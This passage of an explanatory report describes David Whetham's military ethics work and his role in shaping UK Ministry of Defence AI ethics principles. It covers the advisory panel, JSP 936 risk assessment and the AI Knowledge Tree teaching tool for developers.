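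Whetham cited the study in his review when he suggested that armed forces might one day screen for such traits. But he denied that a few "bad apples" could explain everything, because the evidence did not suggest that the Australian deployment began with the murder of detainees. The study and the review are compatible, because personality may help explain why one soldier behaves worse than another in the same unit but changes too slowly to account for the unit's decline over a few years.

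Some evidence also suggests that teaching helps. During a long deployment in Iraq, leaders in a US infantry brigade used film clips to discuss ethics with their soldiers. Whetham reports that soldiers afterwards described less unethical conduct than a sample from the same brigade had before the training, and that they were more willing to report it. King's lacks this kind of comparison for its own courses. The evidence is still fairly weak, because violence in Iraq was falling over the same months.

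### Patience

*Military Virtues* (2019), which Whetham edited with Michael Skerker and Don Carrick, is a practical guide to the character service people need. According to The Forge's *Book Review*, it has 38 contributors and covers 14 virtues, each with case studies. Whetham and Payne cited the chapter on patience in their 2019 post on AI.

A 2015 incident described in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019) shows why patience matters and is difficult. An American drone crew was supporting troops who had split into two groups, with enemy fighters between them, when a controller on the ground asked the crew to strike a particular spot. A patient crew would check again where the friendly troops were, but the delay could get those troops killed. Patience here means judging whether more time will bring better information.

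Software could distort that judgement by leading commanders to act too soon or wait too long. Whetham mainly fears that an apparent answer will tempt them to act too soon. His Australian interviewer, Brigadier John Fenwick, feared that they would keep waiting for more complete data, and Whetham agreed that this was also a risk. Michael Robillard, a former US Army Ranger and another contributor to *Military Virtues*, describes staying silent about wrongdoing because he was waiting for an unmistakable moment of immorality before he acted.

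### Practice in moral judgement

If people acquire good character through practice, members of the armed forces may develop less of it when machines make decisions for them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" and applied the idea to the military in 2013. On her account, moral judgement is a skill that people develop by repeatedly making real decisions and living with the results. Autonomous systems would take over many of those decisions, so fewer soldiers would develop the skill. The loss would also weaken human control, because a person who supervises a weapon needs the judgement to know when to stop it. Whetham also starts from the view that character is a habit, but he does not make this argument in his writing on AI.

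One reply to Vallor is that experience of war doesn't reliably build good character. It made some of the Australian soldiers worse. Whetham's review also cites research on British Army officers, whose agreement with the Army's values was strongest among cadets, fell among lieutenants and captains, and only partly recovered among majors. If being on operations can weaken good habits, spending less time there may damage character less than Vallor feared.

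Armed forces can also deliberately create chances to practise, as airlines do with simulators that prepare pilots for rare emergencies. Whetham told the Australian Defence College that he was helping with a new judgement-training tool at Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers. Trainees respond to a scenario, then immediately discuss what they did and whether it was right. The aim is to do the hard thinking beforehand, until a good response is almost "muscle memory", because he does not expect anyone to work through an ethical checklist under fire.

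This seems a good answer to Vallor for now, but it depends on who leads the discussion. Whetham wants instructors with operational experience, because that experience makes a scenario feel real to young officers who have none. If machines take over most of the difficult decisions, later generations of instructors will have less of that experience to pass on.

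## How has Whetham tried to shape the way UK defence builds and uses AI?

David Whetham has tried to influence the choices engineers make when they build military AI by advising the MoD on its AI ethics principles and leading a team that teaches the principles to developers. Engineers' judgement matters as well as officers', because before a recommendation reaches an officer, engineers have chosen the data behind it, what the screen shows and how easily a user can reject the answer.

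### A panel without a vote

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) began planning an AI ethics panel in 2020. In the panel's terms of reference, the MoD (2020) expected that AI might change everything the department does, and wanted to adopt it without losing industry's trust or departing from the public's values. The panel first met on 1 March 2021 and advised the second permanent secretary, the senior civil servant responsible for AI ethics. Officials asked members for "honest and open advice and scrutiny" and told them they would have no formal decision-making power (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute*, 2021).

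The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists fifteen members, five of them the ministry's officials and officers. The outsiders included Whetham and other academics, Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

The panel had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which appeared as an annex to the same document. Whetham criticised that policy in 2025, calling the British approach to defining such weapons "disingenuous".

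By then, the Ministry of Defence had accepted part of what he and Kenneth Payne argued about automatic defences in their 2019 blog post. In its 2022 policy, the ministry conceded that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need weapons that fire faster than a person could react, and added that people can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. Nothing shows that the blog post prompted this. The ministry still maintained that it had no "fully autonomous weapon systems".

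### How the principles changed

Officials brought five draft principles to the first meeting. The published version kept the number but changed three of the names.

| Draft, March 2021 | Published, June 2022 | What the published principle requires |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Human-Centricity | Teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action |
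| Accountability | Responsibility | Named people must answer for a system and have defined means of controlling it |
| Explainability and Understanding | Understanding | The people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role |
| Bias and Harm Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation | Those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm, and reduce them |
| Reliability | Reliability | A system must be secure and perform within limits that the ministry keeps testing |

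Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher of technology, thought the humanity principle too uncontroversial to be useful, and Moyes was among those who found it unclear and too close to the law of armed conflict. At the second meeting, members asked whether the principle could cover environmental damage, and whether the ministry might sometimes have an ethical obligation to develop AI. The published text includes environmental effects and allows that there may be a strong ethical case for a system that would lead to a better outcome.

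The accountability principle caused the most interesting disagreement. Taddeo objected that the draft conflated responsibility and accountability, and said moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Moyes wanted to separate accountability from control. Merel Ekelhof, an expert on military AI who attended in a personal capacity, agreed that the two should be separate principles, but doubted that control was relevant outside weapons, since people already delegate a great deal to other software.

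The ministry changed the title to "Responsibility" and kept all three ideas under it. People must be responsible for a system, so that somebody is accountable for its outcomes, and they must have defined means of control. The published principle has the advantage of making the necessary control depend on the risk. As Ekelhof's doubt helps to show, a separate principle of control would have to cover both a missile and a payroll program, and a standard loose enough for payroll would be too weak for the missile. But the published principle also makes it easier for a project team to assume that it has dealt with control by naming a responsible officer.

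### How much of this was Whetham's work?

King's College London credited Whetham with "vital insight" that helped shape the principles. The published papers neither confirm nor disprove this. He attended the first meeting, but none of the comments in the minutes has his initials beside it. The Ministry of Defence blacked out several comments before releasing the document, but each of those has another member's initials. Three more comments have no initials and read like continuations of somebody else's remarks. Whetham sent apologies for the second meeting, on 26 March, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2021) for that day.

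However, the minutes may not record everything Whetham contributed, because officials said on 26 March that they might consult members informally before publication. Even so, he was one of many advisers. Civil servants wrote the drafts with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, after consulting more than a hundred experts. Whetham had access and probably some influence, but nobody outside the process can attribute a specific phrase to him.

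Whetham called the principles a good foundation but said there was "still much work to do in operationalising these principles", by which he meant building them into the ministry's planning and daily practice. The officials who had worked on them also warned, in CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), that principles and policy would not be enough to ensure ethical outcomes.

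### Secrecy and delay

Drone Wars UK, a campaign group critical of armed drones, obtained the papers of the panel's first five meetings through a freedom of information request and published them in 2023. Its main complaints were that the ministry had refused to publish the minutes, although panel members kept asking for openness, and that project teams still had no guidance on applying the principles more than a year after they appeared.

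Taddeo, a member of the panel, supported much of this when she spoke in that role to a House of Lords committee. She thought the panel was a step in the right direction, but said members had so far only received drafts and commented on them. She wanted other bodies to have "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations".

The ministry changed course after the complaint about secrecy, perhaps partly because of it. In December 2023 the Lords committee recommended that the ministry publish the panel's membership and minutes, and by September 2024 the second permanent secretary was describing publication as routine. The panel still met less often than officials had promised. Quarterly meetings would have brought the total to about twenty by December 2025, but the panel held only its eleventh that month.

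Taddeo demanded a veto, a stronger power than any the Ministry of Defence has granted the panel. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's report on responsible AI, called the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles. That may be true, but helping to write principles does not give the panel the power to stop a project that violates them.

### From principles to orders

The ministry published the missing guidance in November 2024 as JSP 936, a directive that applies to every MoD project involving AI. Each defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that its projects have dealt with the five principles. The ministry had appointed eighteen of these officers by September 2024. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) show that the panel had already discussed the approach in May 2024, when the Army and the Submarine Delivery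 Agency were due to explain how they were applying it.

Project teams must also assess ethical risks. Dstl showed the panel a toolkit for doing so in September 2024. In the first stage, a team lists a system's likely benefits, its ethical risks and ways to reduce those risks. If any risk scores medium or higher, the team moves to a second stage and consults specialists and the people the system will affect. Someone more senior must approve high risks, with help from ethics experts. The team logs the risks and what it did about them.

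Official statements differ on how binding JSP 936 is. A defence minister, Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that the directive "mandates" that all uses of AI address safety, ethics and law. But in a cover note to the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the formal title of JSP 936, officials described it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is reasonable for a department that already had many AI projects under way, but it could let a system enter service before the planned safeguards are in place.

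The ministry also declined to list forbidden systems. It held that whether a system complies depends more on how it works than on what it does, and thought it "much more likely" that a team could make an idea acceptable than that it could not. A good argument for this is that a list would forbid too much or too little, since the same vehicle-recognition software might be safe in an empty desert and dangerous in a town. The danger is that officials who expect every problem to have a solution will seldom tell anyone to stop. When one member said at a panel meeting in 2022 that principles could not be seen as obstacles, Drone Wars UK replied that principles are pointless if they never obstruct anything.

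That disagreement has become more urgent as spending has grown. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030 and called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry uses AI. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, raised similar concerns about secrecy and weak safeguards. Drone Wars UK (2026), in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, reported that a new £100 million taskforce on rapid AI development had exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The group did not say whether those controls include the ethical risk assessment.

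### Learning to disagree with a machine

In February 2025 the panel, with Whetham present, discussed *agentic AI*, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. Somebody asked what training people would need to disagree with such a system. Somebody also said that people may know less about AI than they think. The Ministry of Defence did not name the speakers, but the second remark may have been Whetham's, because he told parliamentarians nearly the same thing that September.

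The subject came up again in December 2025, at a meeting whose attendance list does not include Whetham. Officials wanted to revise the 2022 policy, which predates ChatGPT. Members suggested adding agentic AI and cyber security to its list of risks, and saying more about the ethical downsides of not using AI. They also warned that AI might leave people fewer chances to influence a decision, and wanted the Ministry of Defence to establish what its summary calls "ways for the human to disagree with the machine".

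Training alone will not achieve that. If an analyst can accept a recommended target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, even a well-trained analyst will accept more targets late in a shift. Users also need to know which checks the software has not made, because they have little reason to reject a target they think it has already checked. Drone Wars UK reports that after an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had expected the targeting software to flag outdated intelligence.

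The ministry does not appear to have published a revised policy since that meeting, although JSP 936 itself was due for review by November 2026. The panel may no longer exist to advise on either. Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had replaced it with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". In August the ministry's page still described the panel as active, but the page may have been out of date, since it also named the second permanent secretary as chair, a post that officials had left open in December. If Drone Wars UK is right, Whetham has lost his most direct way to influence AI policy unless he sits on the new group.

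### From playing cards to a tree

Whetham has also tried to influence defence through teaching, where his contribution is much easier to see. This work began with the military ethics playing cards, a pack of 54 that soldiers can use for an ordinary game. A group with a spare half-hour can debate the question on a card without a lecturer or a classroom. Whetham told the panel in September 2024 that the cards were now available in digital form and in 12 languages, with a separate medical version and a free app.

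Dstl wanted something similar for the people who build AI. It put the work out to tender in spring 2024 and chose a King's team led by Whetham, working with the firm Compass Ethics. Whetham was therefore advising the ministry on its principles while leading a team under contract to teach those principles. At the panel's first meeting, officials had told members to declare such conflicts of interest and, if necessary, to miss part of a discussion. The competitive tender is some protection, but the panel's approval of the tool is not an independent evaluation.

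The team interviewed hundreds of people and found that many engineers who build military AI had never formally studied ethics. They might also know little about the armed forces' values and how these affect behaviour. In King's College London's *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, the home page of the AI Knowledge Tree, the team explains how it arranged the material for them:

- The *trunk* introduces the five principles.
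- The *roots* cover ethical theory and military values.
- The *leaves* turn the principles into practical questions for a project.
- The *fruit* are case studies in finding, assessing and reducing ethical risks.

A developer can start anywhere in the tool. The team intends it to start discussions early in a project, while the design is still easy to change, and the team warns that it does not replace the risk assessment that JSP 936 requires.

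The first trunk card, King's College London's *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, links each principle to values that the services already teach. For example, it pairs responsibility with integrity and discipline, and human-centricity with courage and respect for others. Some of the links are loose, but they help a civilian engineer understand the language of the people who will use the system.

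The card is less accurate about what the principles require. It tells developers that AI must perform as intended "in all circumstances", whereas the ministry asks for performance within acceptable limits. It also says that systems must be transparent and explainable, but the policy accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain and allows a team to audit a system's outputs instead. A developer who relied on the card could conclude that the ministry demands the impossible and stop taking the principle seriously. The fuller card on understanding, King's College London's *The UK's AI Principles*, avoids this problem by quoting the policy at length before asking questions about it.

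### Working through a risk

An invented case shows what a developer could gain from combining the tree with Dstl's two-stage assessment. In it, a company is building software that uses readings from a finger-clip sensor to rank wounded soldiers for evacuation. The software would clearly help a medic with twenty casualties, who cannot examine them all at once.

The team then looks for bias. Finger sensors estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and in 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that the sensors missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The software could therefore rank a Black soldier as less urgent than he is. Because the fault is well known and could lead to a death, the team scores the risk as high and moves to the second stage.

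The team consults medics and tests the ranking separately for patients with different skin tones. It adds breathing rate and blood pressure, so that one faulty reading matters less. It also has the system show the medic the readings behind each ranking and let the medic change the order with one tap. The team then records who owns the remaining risk, and a senior official decides whether to accept it. If the Army later buys a different sensor, the team repeats the assessment.

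A customer might ask for a setting that puts the Army's own soldiers ahead of wounded prisoners for treatment. It would be simple to build, and an engineer could easily mistake it for an ordinary user preference, but under the Geneva Conventions only medical urgency may decide the order of treatment. An hour studying the foundations of military ethics might reveal the problem, while better test data would not.

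### Does the teaching work?

The evidence so far is mostly about take-up. The cards have been translated twelve times, which shows that armed forces want them, and Whetham told the panel of "significant global uptake". For the Knowledge Tree, the February 2025 minutes record "early positive feedback" but give no figures. King's College London advertised a talk that May on the project's background, methods and "effectiveness", but the announcement includes no results. None of this shows that developers who used the tree built safer systems as a result.

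In September 2024, panel members agreed that the cards and principles must not become a box-ticking exercise. They also advised presenting the cards to developers as a help, so that people would use them. On its trunk card, the team similarly describes attention to ethics as a possible "selling point". That is probably the right way to reach a busy engineer, and early attention to risk often saves work. It is less helpful to an engineer who concludes that the company should not build the product at all.

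The tree should be easier to test than ethics teaching for soldiers, because developers leave records, while soldiers' hardest decisions are rare and often have no reliable witness. The ministry could give the tree to some project teams at the start and to others six months later, then ask assessors who do not know which teams had it first to compare their risk logs. The assessors could count the serious risks each team found and how many led to a change in the design. Designs changed or abandoned because of those risks would be much better evidence than a longer log, which would prove little because a team can learn to fill in forms.
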